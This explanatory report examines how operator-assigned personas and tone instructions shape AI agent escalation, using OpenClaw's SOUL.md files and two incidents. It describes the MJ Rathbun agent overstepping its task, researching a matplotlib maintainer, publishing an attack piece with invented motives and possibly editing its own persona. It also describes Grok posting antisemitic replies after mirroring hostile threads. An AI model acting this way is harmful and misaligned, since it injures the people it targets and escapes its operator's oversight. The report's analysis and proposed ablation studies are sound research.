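# How operator-assigned personas and invented backstories change agent escalation in conflicts

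## What operators write into a persona, and what counts as escalation

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and often with a memory. It can send an email or edit a file, check the result and choose its next step. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. The operator, who may be a business or a person at home, then configures the agent and runs it.

Operators often give an agent a persona, a character for the model to adopt, defined by a name, traits, values, a past or a manner of speech. This is usually harmless decoration, but its effect becomes a practical question when someone refuses the agent something, such as when a shop denies it a refund or an editor rejects its work. An agent with a proud character and an invented career might argue longer and more bitterly than the same agent without them, or the persona might change only its wording. In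 this report, escalation means a move that raises the stakes or hostility of a conflict compared with the previous move.

### How an agent is put together

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, and it keeps nothing between sessions. An agent looks like a lasting individual only because of text that other software gives the model. The most important piece of that text is the system prompt, a block of instructions the model receives before any messages.

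OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in November 2025, is a convenient example, because it builds much of the system prompt from plain text files that anyone can open and edit. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists the main ones:

- SOUL.md is the persona file. It holds the agent's character, tone and boundaries.
- IDENTITY.md holds its name and emoji.
- AGENTS.md holds operating rules, such as when to ask permission.
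- USER.md describes the person the agent works for.
- Dated daily notes record what happened, and MEMORY.md keeps what the agent should remember for longer.

According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software copies the standing files into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session and truncates any that are too long. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes this as happening on every turn, with a default limit of 20,000 characters per file. Either way, the persona is in place before any refusal. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default AGENTS.md of spring 2026, which instructed the agent to start by reading SOUL.md, then USER.md, then the notes for today and yesterday.

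The agent also has tools for reading and changing files and running commands, and a schedule that starts it even when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page gives the current default as one check every 30 minutes. At each of these 48 daily checks, the agent can return to an argument that an ordinary chatbot would have dropped when the user closed the window.

The agent can rewrite much of this material. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes agents that can read, edit and extend any of their own files. OpenClaw's default persona file, the *SOUL.md template*, ends with a statement that the file is "yours to evolve", on the sole condition that the agent tell the user about changes. The agent also writes its own daily notes from the start, so it can write "the editor dismissed my work again" on Monday and read the line as background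 fact on Tuesday. By the time of a quarrel, the operator may have written only part of the persona, which makes it harder to judge whether the operator's persona was to blame.

Wilson and colleagues prevented the agent from editing its persona by withholding permission to write to SOUL.md. The persona file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ends with an instruction not to modify it, which is a much weaker measure because an instruction in a prompt doesn't lock the file. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code. The model treats instruction files as context, so an operator who wants to block an action for certain needs a separate mechanism. For example, a persona file can include an instruction never to post in public, but the agent can still post if its permissions allow it.

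### Backstory, ambition and emotion

The stock OpenClaw persona is fairly mild. It opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the agent to have opinions and to disagree, but also to remember that it is a guest in somebody's life and to check before taking public actions nobody asked for. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* pushes further towards bluntness, with a ready-made prompt that gives the agent strong opinions and lets it swear, though it advises against turning the file into a life story. Hermes, another agent framework, also has a SOUL.md, and its maker, Nous Research, recommends using it to set how the agent responds to disagreement. So even an off-the-shelf persona can affect how an agent handles a refusal, although the OpenClaw default doesn't give the agent a past, a rank or a grievance.

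Operators who want more character add some mixture of the following. The example lines are invented.

- A **backstory** is a set of invented facts about the agent's past: "You spent nine years at a newspaper that closed because nobody listened to you."
- An **ambition instruction** gives the agent high status or a goal of its own to defend: "You are the best analyst in the country and you intend to be recognised for it."
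- An **emotion instruction** tells the agent to feel or express emotions: "When people wrong you it hurts, and you let them know."

Real files mix these together. In the one from *Is this machine playing?*, lines saying that the agent was born in its world, gets bored easily and hates acting blindly appear next to lines about strong opinions and swearing that closely match OpenClaw's own prompt. The newspaper line above also combines a backstory with a grievance. "You grew up by the sea and like trains" is a backstory too, but there is little reason to expect it to have the same effect on a quarrel.

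### What to count in a transcript

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise a town's budget for a local newsletter. The editor rejects the piece in one sentence, saying the figures are last year's, and the agent replies with five sentences.

| Sentence in the agent's reply | How to count it |
|---|---|
| "You have never wanted outside writers here." | Taking it personally |
| "My method was careful and I checked every table twice." | Self-justification |
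| "I have also drafted a history of the town's debt since 1920." | Tangent |
| "If this does not run, I will write to your readers myself." | Escalation |
| "Where can I find this year's figures?" | None: the agent has returned to the task |

These labels describe the text and the actions. They imply nothing about whether the agent feels anything.

Taking it personally means treating a decision about the work as a judgement on the agent, or explaining the decision by the other party's motives. Self-criticism such as "You are right, I am hopeless at this" also counts, because an apologetic agent may have stopped discussing the budget just as an angry one may have. Self-justification means defending earlier conduct instead of correcting it or returning to the task. If the editor had misread the date and the figures were current, pointing that out would answer the objection and should not count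 as self-justification.

A tangent is activity that serves neither the assigned task nor the operator's request. The tool log matters as much as the reply, because an agent may do a lot of unrequested work on a history of municipal debt and mention it in only one sentence. If the operator told the agent to keep a blog, a blog post is not a tangent, even if the editor doesn't want it.

Researchers who count such behaviour automatically use either word lists or judges. Wilson and colleagues use a word list: they count phrases such as "I disagree", "However" and "But", and divide by the number of sentences. This method is simple and easy to repeat, but it measures contradiction in general. It would count "But where can I find this year's figures?" and miss the accusation about outside writers. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model to sort each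 response into categories, and reports how often the category of interest turned up over repeated runs. This method captures meaning better, but its results are sensitive to wording. One score, for in-character rationalisation by a model playing Voldemort, fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

### Three explanations for a bad reply

If the budget agent's persona file had all three elements, one explanation for its reply is that the model was acting out the character the operator gave it.

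This rests on an account of language models as players of characters. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that a model learns by predicting the next words in a vast amount of human writing, so when given a description of a person, it continues with what such a person might say. They compare it more to an improviser than to an actor with a script, because the character becomes more specific as the conversation goes on and familiar plots shape it. A prompt with a love triangle, for example, can produce a rejected lover. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training keeps this ability to play characters and refines one in particular, the helpful Assistant, which users meet when nobody assigns a persona. The main rival view is that the model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask,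 in which case knowing the character would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues reject the idea of a true self behind the roles. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views between the two and say they are unsure how complete their own account is.

Some of this dispute can stay open when an agent quarrels with an editor, because readers get the agent's letter whether it is playing a role or really acting for itself. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that this difference starts to look moot once a role-playing agent has tools such as email.

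It matters whether a persona changes what an agent does as well as how it sounds, and the evidence on this is mixed. Berczi and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a persona known as Spiral described itself almost entirely as that persona, but still refused all 40 harmful requests. When a two-sentence system prompt gave GPT-4.1 their Voldemort persona, however, the model offered advice on silencing critical journalists. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined both what models said and their internal activity, using probes that estimate from that activity whether a model treats a statement as true. A model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin asserted that a luminiferous aether carries light, but largely backed down when a user questioned it. Across such personas, the probe readings for false period beliefs barely changed, although heavier kinds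 of training changed both the readings and what the models said. An operator's text file is a light intervention by comparison, so an agent's wounded tone is weak evidence that anything else about it has changed.

The second explanation puts more weight on the model's trained dispositions. The same persona takes hold more strongly in some models than in others. On Berczi and colleagues' scale of how deeply a model adopts a character, the Voldemort system prompt scored 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Models also produce emotional language that no operator requested. Marks and colleagues mention Claude models expressing distress at repeated harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expressing panic while playing Pokémon and reasoning worse at the same time. An agent could therefore sound hurt without any instruction about emotion. Marks and colleagues would attribute this to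 a character too, the human-like default Assistant. On their view, the two explanations differ partly over whether the operator wrote the character that appears in the conflict, in a text file, or the developer created it in training.

Another possibility is that the task, the permissions and the lack of review may matter most. Without access to the newsletter's readers, the agent could not have written to them, whatever its temperament, and a person approving outgoing messages would probably have stopped the one it sent them. A task that counts as done only when the editor accepts the piece gives any agent a reason to keep arguing. Scheduled runs can lead to tangents by starting an agent when it has nothing to do. The default AGENTS.md of spring 2026 told agents to ask before sending emails or posting in public, but it headed its section on scheduled checks "Be Proactive!"

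Both the persona and the permissions could contribute. A persona might lead an agent to write an insult that loose permissions then let it publish, in which case removing either would have made the incident at the newsletter less severe.

### Why one incident is not enough

A real incident combines several possible causes of escalation, so their effects are hard to separate. When the coding agent MJ Rathbun attacked a maintainer who had rejected its contribution, it had a persona, a model, a task and the freedom to publish, and nobody saw what the same agent would have done without one of them. Chance also plays a part, because models pick their words partly at random and the same files might have produced a polite reply an hour later. Reported incidents are also a skewed sample, because people write about the agent that attacked someone and hardly ever about agents with equally grandiose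 personas that replied politely and fixed the bug.

An ablation reruns the same situation with one element removed to show how much that element matters. For the budget agent, the experimenter would keep the model, tools, task and refusal the same, delete only the newspaper backstory, and run each version perhaps 50 times. If 20 of the 50 replies question the editor's motives with the backstory and 5 do without it, the backstory accounts for most of those replies. If the counts are 20 and 19, something else is the cause. A careful experimenter would also replace the deleted backstory with a neutral line of similar length, so that prompt length doesn't affect the comparison.

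Removing one ingredient at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. High status, for example, may have no effect unless the agent also has permission to be emotional. Covering every combination of the three ingredients takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 personas. Testing those on two models, each with and without permission to publish, makes 32 conditions, or 1,600 runs at 50 per condition. That is practical for a single exchange of messages but much less so for an agent that works for weeks. Those longer runs are also where persona drift, a change in the character the model displays over a long interaction, has time to appear.

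Wilson and colleagues came fairly close to this design with live agents. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents: one with default settings, four with different persona files, four with different models and four with different operating rules. Each condition had only one agent, and because they swapped whole persona files, their comparison cannot show which sentence in a file had an effect. At every session, the experimenters also reminded the persona group, but not the model group, to engage according to its SOUL.md personality. This may have made the personas' effects look stronger than they would be in an agent working without reminders.

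## The coding agent that attacked a maintainer after a rejection

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that looked for bugs in scientific software and offered fixes on GitHub. In February 2026 a volunteer maintainer rejected one of its fixes, and within hours the agent published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer, the agent and the operator all wrote about the incident, and the operator released the persona file, so outsiders can compare the assigned persona with what the agent did.

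### From the closed pull request to the shutdown

The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh explained that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions. The project had therefore started to require that any new code involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

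The agent had picked up an open issue (a listed task) to replace one function with a faster equivalent. According to Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a blog post the agent wrote afterwards, it found three places where the swap was safe and measured a 36% fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It then opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its code into the project. Shambaugh closed the request with a comment that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib reserves some issues for people new to open source, as Shambaugh later explained to the agent on the same pull request.

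The agent looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and searched the wider internet for personal information. It then wrote an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed pull request. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the agent's comment on the pull request, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh complained that the article presented invented details as fact.

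*Two Hours of War* is also dated 11 February. Rathbun recorded a "scathing blog post" and a "permanent public record" under the heading "Counterattack". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

The agent posted an apology within about two days, but the attack stayed online. The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about that work.

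Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quoted parts of the operator's statement in the fourth instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their data from it. Shambaugh thought the operator's apology was half-hearted and asked them to shut the agent down. Its GitHub account became inactive soon afterwards.

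### Where the agent made it personal

Shambaugh's stated reason for the rejection concerned who should do the task, but the agent attributed the decision to his state of mind. It wrote in the article, "It threatened him," and a few lines later, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." *Two Hours of War* ends with a similar claim, that people who block such work are "protecting their ego".

This refusal was unusual, though, because it was about the contributor being an AI. Any agent that discussed the decision would have had to discuss that, so the article's talk of prejudice is weak evidence of a touchy persona. It would be stronger evidence if Shambaugh had objected to a bug. The motives the agent invented are better evidence, because nothing about fear or competition appeared in the refusal and the project had an ordinary reason for it.

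The agent began justifying itself in the article's opening lines, where it insisted that Shambaugh had closed the request "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything." It then compared its 36% speed-up with a 25% speed-up of Shambaugh's that the project had accepted. Both numbers may be right, but nobody had disputed them. A faster benchmark doesn't address the objection that a task is for human newcomers. Asking whether another issue was open to agents would have addressed it, or at least moved the work along.

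It is harder to say how much of this was a tangent. The operator had told the agent to blog often and to document its dealings on GitHub, so a post about a closed pull request was arguably part of the job. The job did not include digging up personal information about the maintainer or campaigning for AI contributor rights. Only one of the three things the agent listed as its work in *Two Hours of War* is code.

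*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a survey of AI misbehaviour outside the laboratory, lists the article as an "escalatory, manipulative response to achieve its goal of code acceptance". The article was escalatory, but it is less certain that the agent's goal was to get its code accepted. Only one of the next steps it listed could have achieved that, an appeal to the other maintainers, and the agent planned only to consider it. The other steps seem aimed at pursuing a grievance.

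### The persona file, line by line

skills421's *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (2026) includes a copy of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md from the same month. Setting Rathbun's file beside it shows what somebody, or something, had changed.

| Rathbun's file | OpenClaw's default, February 2026 | Bearing on a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Gives high status, which a rejection contradicts |
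| "Just answer", with no pleasantries | Be "genuinely helpful", with no pleasantries | Mostly tone, but the word "helpful" has gone |
| "Have strong opinions"; commit to a take | "Have opinions"; disagreement is allowed | Favours a firm accusation over a hedged one |
| "Don't stand down"; "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" | No equivalent | Calls for confrontation |
| Figure it out first, then ask | Almost the same | Favours research over questions |
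| "Brevity is mandatory" | "Concise when needed, thorough when it matters" | Restraint |
| "Call things out"; "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating" | No equivalent | Invites criticism, with some restraint |
| Be funny, and swear "when it lands" | Finding things amusing is allowed | Tone |
| "Champion Free Speech" | No equivalent | Could serve as a reason to publish |
| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | Keep private things private; "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" | Restraint, then a very wide licence |
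| "Not a slop programmer. Just be good and perfect!" | "Not a corporate drone. Not a sycophant. Just... good." | Sets a standard that a rejection contradicts |
| Update these files, and tell the user if this one changes | The same | Allows the agent to alter its own persona |

Of the three ingredients that operators add, this file contains only an ambition instruction. It gives the agent no backstory, such as a career or earlier quarrels, and no instruction to feel or express emotion. The closest it comes to one is the line about bullying, which casts opposition as mistreatment before anybody has opposed the agent. The case can therefore test status and confrontation, but the file combines the two by calling the agent "God" and ordering it "Don't stand down", and one incident can't show which of them mattered.

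In its public profile, *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent claimed "profound expertise" in five programming languages and an interest in earning cryptocurrency to pay for computing power. The persona file mentions neither. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the agent's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, so the name seems to come from her. None of this gives the agent a past that could cause a grudge. If the published persona file is genuine and complete, an agent can write a wounded and hostile article without an invented biography or any instruction about feelings.

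The agent also followed its persona selectively. It took a strong position and pushed back, as the file required, but it published 1,100 words despite the line "Brevity is mandatory", and most people would say it broke the rule against being an asshole. *Two Hours of War* contains no jokes or swearing. Anyone who thinks the agent was simply acting out its persona has to explain why it favored the confrontational lines. One possible reason is that "Don't stand down" is a clear order, while "Don't be an asshole" leaves room for interpretation. A model that has already described the maintainer as prejudiced could present an exposé as justified. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

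The omissions from Rathbun's file may matter as much as its contents. The file doesn't include a line about asking before acting externally, a reminder that the agent is a guest, or the February default's warning to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public".

The ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* may explain both the additions to Rathbun's file and the gaps in it. Several of the prompt's lines, including those on opinions, brevity, humour and swearing, match Rathbun's nearly word for word. A change of pronoun suggests that a model did the rewriting. The prompt has "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so", in the operator's voice, and Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." The prompt also tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate, and a model could easily have counted "ask before acting externally" as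 one. The guide is undated, so the prompt may have reached Rathbun's file by another route, or the two may share an older source.

The persona file from *Is this machine playing?* contains similar stock lines. If such lines are common, they explain little about why this agent attacked someone, and the distinctive parts of Rathbun's character are the God line, "Don't stand down", free speech and "fair game".

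Shambaugh was struck by "how unremarkable" the file was. It contains no instruction to do harm and no jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety training). Shambaugh quoted a blogger, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration" but suspected that the lines about God and free speech may have set the agent off. Shambaugh also concluded that the file was "primed for drama". Both descriptions seem fair, because no single line is alarming but nearly every change from the default encourages more confidence and less checking.

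### What else could have produced the article

The operator's instructions about the blog are a strong alternative to the persona as an explanation for the attack. The operator had told the agent to build a website, blog frequently about its work and reflect on improvements, so that the operator could read the site instead of getting messages. This meant the agent also used its public blog to report to its operator. It published a complaint there that another agent might have sent privately, with the maintainer's name in the title.

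The operator had also taught the agent not to ask before acting. By their own account, they usually answered its reports of pull request comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Another typical message was "respond how you want". Even an agent with the default persona might have taken such messages to override the line about asking first. The current *SOUL.md template* might not have helped either, since its check covers only public actions nobody asked for, and this operator had asked for a blog.

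The operator said nobody read the article before it went up. One reader of The Shamblog, who builds agent software, argued that the real flaw was that "the entire safety layer lived inside that document". This is a good point about the engineering, but an approval step only helps if the approver reads the article, and someone who replies "respond how you want" may well click "approve" without reading.

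The agent's task and schedule also added some pressure. Its job was to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, so a closed request meant that attempt had failed. It also ran timed reminders to check for mentions and respond to issues. The operator let it manage these itself, so it would have returned to the dispute without being told to.

The model is the least known part of the story. The operator switched between several models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, and AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the underlying model as unidentified. This is a serious gap because the same persona affects some models much more than others. The model that wrote the article may have been unusually responsive to the persona, or unusually combative even without one. It could also have learned this behavior in training, because the internet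 is full of angry posts by people whose contributions were rejected. Another reader of Shambaugh's blog made this argument, describing such programs as mimics with no feelings to hurt.

The remaining possibility is that the agent wrote part of its own persona. The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, and that they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. If the agent added "Don't stand down" after reading other agents' posts, then the operator didn't write the most confrontational line in the file, and the persona came partly from the agent's experience. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as their reason for denying their own agents write access to SOUL.md.

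Shambaugh weighed self-editing against the simpler idea that the operator wrote the file roughly as published, and guessed that the truth lay in between. Shambaugh noted that many lines look like AI writing and that the default file invites changes, which both support self-editing. The stock prompt weakens the first point, because it could have produced those lines in a single paste, with no gradual drift. "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "1st ammendment" look like a person's typing, which counts against self-editing. The misspelt "ammendment" is in the free speech line, one of the two lines that the operator couldn't account for. The operator also had an obvious interest in playing down their part.

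Even a complete history of SOUL.md would leave out much of what shaped the agent. *Agents of Chaos* describes AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules, as the primary file governing an OpenClaw agent's behavior. The operator's short messages and the agent's memory also shaped the agent.

### Who was behind the article

All of this assumes that the agent acted without direction. Shambaugh put the chance of that at 75%, with 20% for an operator who ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and 5% for a human pretending to be an agent.

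The timing is the most concrete evidence. The forensics instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series on The Shamblog, uses GitHub records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared 8 hours into that stretch. The agent also produced two posts of around 1,000 words in quick succession, with research and some obvious fabrications, faster than a person could have done by hand. The style of the posts also suggests an AI wrote them. They have the dashes, bold type and headings typical of AI text, while the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The statement uses curly apostrophes, and the agent's posts use straight ones.

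This is good evidence that a machine wrote the article, and it makes the 5% scenario hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence against the 20% scenario, because an operator could have typed one sentence asking for a takedown at any time during those 59 hours without changing the public record.

The evidence that nobody asked for the attack is weaker. The operator denied directing it or reading it in advance. Shambaugh's copy of the denial includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the sentences before and after it both contain "did not", so this is almost certainly a slip. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who was trolling. The article stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no one was correcting what the agent did. There was also little reason to expect the story to spread.

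The agent said in a GitHub comment that its guidance had come only after the incident. That comment is unreliable, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it much. The agent's and operator's accounts of the guidance also differ somewhat. The operator said that their whole response to the bad feedback had been "you should act more professional". The agent quoted instructions to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". These could be separate messages, but only the operator's logs could show whether they were, and those are not public.

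In support of the 20% scenario, Shambaugh pointed out that the operator is anonymous, waited six days, and could have invented the persona file. The operator could also post to the agent's blog, since their statement appeared there. They may have wanted attention while there was a lot of excitement about OpenClaw. Another possible motive was money, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Shambaugh thought it was more likely the work of opportunists. The agent had stated an interest in cryptocurrency, which makes the coincidence slightly more suspicious but doesn't connect the operator to the coin.

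The case for a human impostor is mostly circumstantial. Nobody had reported an attack like this before, and people do pose as agents. Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. It is unclear whether those humans typed the posts themselves or prompted their agents.

A reader of The Shamblog who signed as Évelyne raised the most interesting objection. She thought the article differed too sharply in tone and concerns from the agent's other posts, and she had seen capable models fail to stay in much simpler characters. She suggested instead that the operator was using the agent as a mask. This person would enjoy playing a brilliant programmer, identify with the character, and be hurt when a project rejected it for being an AI. On her account, the persona affected the operator rather than the model.

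Évelyne's theory fits the content of the article well, and the GitHub timings don't rule it out. It is harder to reconcile with the operator's statement, in which they seem to have barely been paying attention, though someone hiding their involvement would want to give that impression. Shambaugh's 75% estimate looks reasonable if one broadly believes the operator, but too high otherwise.

### No rerun with lines removed

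As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the attack with lines of the persona file removed, so there are no figures on how often an agent with this file retaliates or how much the God line or "Don't stand down" contributes.

The closest experiment, in *Is this machine playing?*, did not involve conflict. The researchers reran five Claude Code agents in their virtual island world for 30 hours without a SOUL.md persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up, which gives some reason to doubt that a persona file controls what an agent spends its time on. But the test included only five agents, the researchers changed the persona and the system prompt together, and a list of activities wouldn't show whether an agent had become ruder.

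An exact repeat of the Rathbun case is impossible without the model, the memory files and the message history, but an approximate one would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could set up a private copy of a software project, have a scripted maintainer close the agent's pull request, and count how often the agent publishes something about the maintainer's motives. The experimenter would first compare the default file with the default plus "Don't stand down", then compare Rathbun's full file with and without the rule about asking before acting externally. Each version would need runs with and without the order to blog. The refusal should also vary, with half the agents told that their code has a bug and half that the task is for humans, because Rathbun faced only the second kind of refusal in this dispute.

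## Grok's tone instructions of July 2025

In July 2025 @grok, an agent with an account on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The agent runs on Grok models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The scandal was much bigger than Rathbun's. xAI said it had run the kind of test that is missing for Rathbun, and it blamed three lines of instructions about tone.

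xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, both trained the model and deployed it. It therefore had to decide which part of its own work was at fault.

### Two changes to the instructions

Anyone on X can type "@grok" in a post and get an automatic, public reply. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 of these requests with their replies and found that 79.8% came inside existing threads. So, alongside xAI's instructions, the model's input usually includes what strangers have written in the thread.

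On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to PolitiFact, xAI updated Grok's public system prompt over that holiday weekend. In the new version, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that such claims had to be "well substantiated". Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday.

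The second, less visible change was an update to the code feeding @grok, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, according to xAI's statement of 12 July, reproduced on the Dutch page *groks instructies*. The update accidentally added eleven old instructions to what the model received. The hostile replies drew wide attention on Tuesday. According to the Daily Dot, the uproar began with an account called "Cindy Steinberg" that was probably fake. @grok's hostile replies also targeted foreign politicians. eWeek reported that people accused it of insulting Turkey's President Erdoğan and his late mother, and that a Turkish court ordered restrictions on its content.

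xAI switched the account off at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, a little over 16 hours after the update. It also removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the public prompt and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted. For a while, The Decoder reported, Grok either stayed silent or answered only with images.

### The three lines

xAI's statement says that its staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the instructions responsible. It names three of the eleven:

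- one saying that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one telling it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in its response
- one telling it to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post

Willison (2025) quoted the same three lines on the day xAI published them, so the reports of xAI's explanation are accurate. According to xAI, the lines led @grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

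In a hypothetical thread, one user writes, "Cyclists are parasites and the council grovels to them." A second user tags @grok and asks how many cyclists use the road.

1. The software gives the model both posts along with xAI's instructions. Without the tone line, the insult is only background to a question about traffic.
2. With the tone line, the insult also becomes a sample of how to write. Nothing in the line tells the model to copy slang but leave out contempt.
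3. The line about offending people takes away a reason to soften the reply. The third line asks for something engaging that isn't already in the thread, so the model can't just echo "parasites" and may come up with a fresh insult.
4. A cyclist reads the reply and answers angrily, tagging @grok. The thread now contains two contemptuous posts, one of them Grok's own, and an angry one aimed at Grok. The model reflects the tone again.
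5. Other users notice and tag the account to see what it will do next.

Mirroring alone would keep hostility at the same level, which is already a problem when a neutral answer might have calmed the thread. Mirroring becomes escalation when the model also has to add something new. xAI didn't make this point about the third line, but it follows from the wording.

An agent can behave this way without a proud or wounded character. The eleven lines gave @grok a manner of speech and a few traits, such as being "maximally based" (internet slang for boldly indifferent to approval), but no past, ambition or feelings, and nobody had refused it anything. Rathbun's "Don't stand down" instruction meant fighting regardless of what the other side did, whereas @grok's tone line made its hostility depend on what other people had written.

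### Mirroring in ordinary months

Some outside evidence suggests that Grok mirrors hostile users. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09%, and three people then read them all. The toxic replies clustered around two situations, one where a user asked Grok to play a character, such as a swearing Snoop Dogg, and one where a user was abusive or profane and Grok copied the style.

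Grok sometimes matched a user's tone without escalating the conflict. In one exchange, a user swore at Grok after asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok told the user to "chill" and then explained, swearing heavily itself, what heat does to muscle proteins. In other replies it did insult users. Migliarini and colleagues found that when people were merely trying to provoke Grok, it rarely confronted them and usually deflected with a joke or a change of subject.

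This supports the mechanism xAI described, but it provides little evidence about the July incident itself. The detector found no identity attacks in the dataset, even though the dataset covers the day @grok was posting antisemitic remarks. Either the detector missed them or, more likely, X had deleted the worst posts before the researchers collected them. Migliarini and colleagues warn about such deletions and call their toxicity rate a lower bound. They had also halved their sampling rate in July. They didn't compare Grok with and without a tone instruction, so the mirroring they saw could have come from a prompt or from training.

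### How far to believe xAI

xAI deserves some credit for naming exact lines, because that makes its claim testable. But it published no figures: no number of runs, and no rate of hostile replies with and without each line. Readers can't tell whether one line did most of the damage or whether all three had to be present. Nor can they tell how xAI cleared the other eight, one of which ordered Grok to mention any news or world event related to a post. That is close to an order to go off on tangents.

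xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" is harder to accept. None of the eleven lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The hateful material had to come from somewhere else, and the candidates are the model's training, the posts in the thread and anything it looked up. PolitiFact pointed to Grok's training material as well as its instructions. A different model might have received the same three lines and come out rude but not antisemitic.

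xAI does have one good argument on its side. It said that no other service using its models was affected, which suggests that the model didn't behave this way without the added lines. This is a weaker comparison than it looks, though, because a private chat with Grok also lacks the strangers, the audience and the hostile thread.

Critics offer one main alternative explanation, that the behaviour came from a deliberate change of direction and not from stale code. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had promised an overhaul. In an interview with Fortune, Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI non-profit CivAI, linked Grok's rightward tilt to the new public prompt. Michigan Public also traced the behaviour to that update. On this view, xAI set out to make Grok less deferential, and the change went further than it intended.

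The timing gives the critics some support. The Daily Dot reported that users had found strange replies going back to 5 July, more than two days before the accidental update. The update can't explain those replies, but they weren't necessarily antisemitic, so it could still have made things much worse.

xAI called the eleven lines "deprecated", which suggests that @grok had run on them before. This also complicates xAI's account, because if @grok hadn't praised Hitler then, something else must have been new in July. The lines may have become dangerous only in combination with the weekend's prompt or a changed model. Testing that would take four versions of @grok, with and without each of the two changes, and xAI didn't say whether it tried this.

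Musk offered a third explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. People certainly baited it, which fits the mirroring account well.

xAI also had a record of blaming prompts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how the company attributed Grok's unprompted talk of "white genocide" in May 2025 to a changed system prompt, as it had an earlier incident in February. This could be a convenient habit, since an unauthorised or accidental prompt change is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. It could also simply be true. A prompt is the quickest part of such a system to change, and therefore the easiest to break in a hurry.

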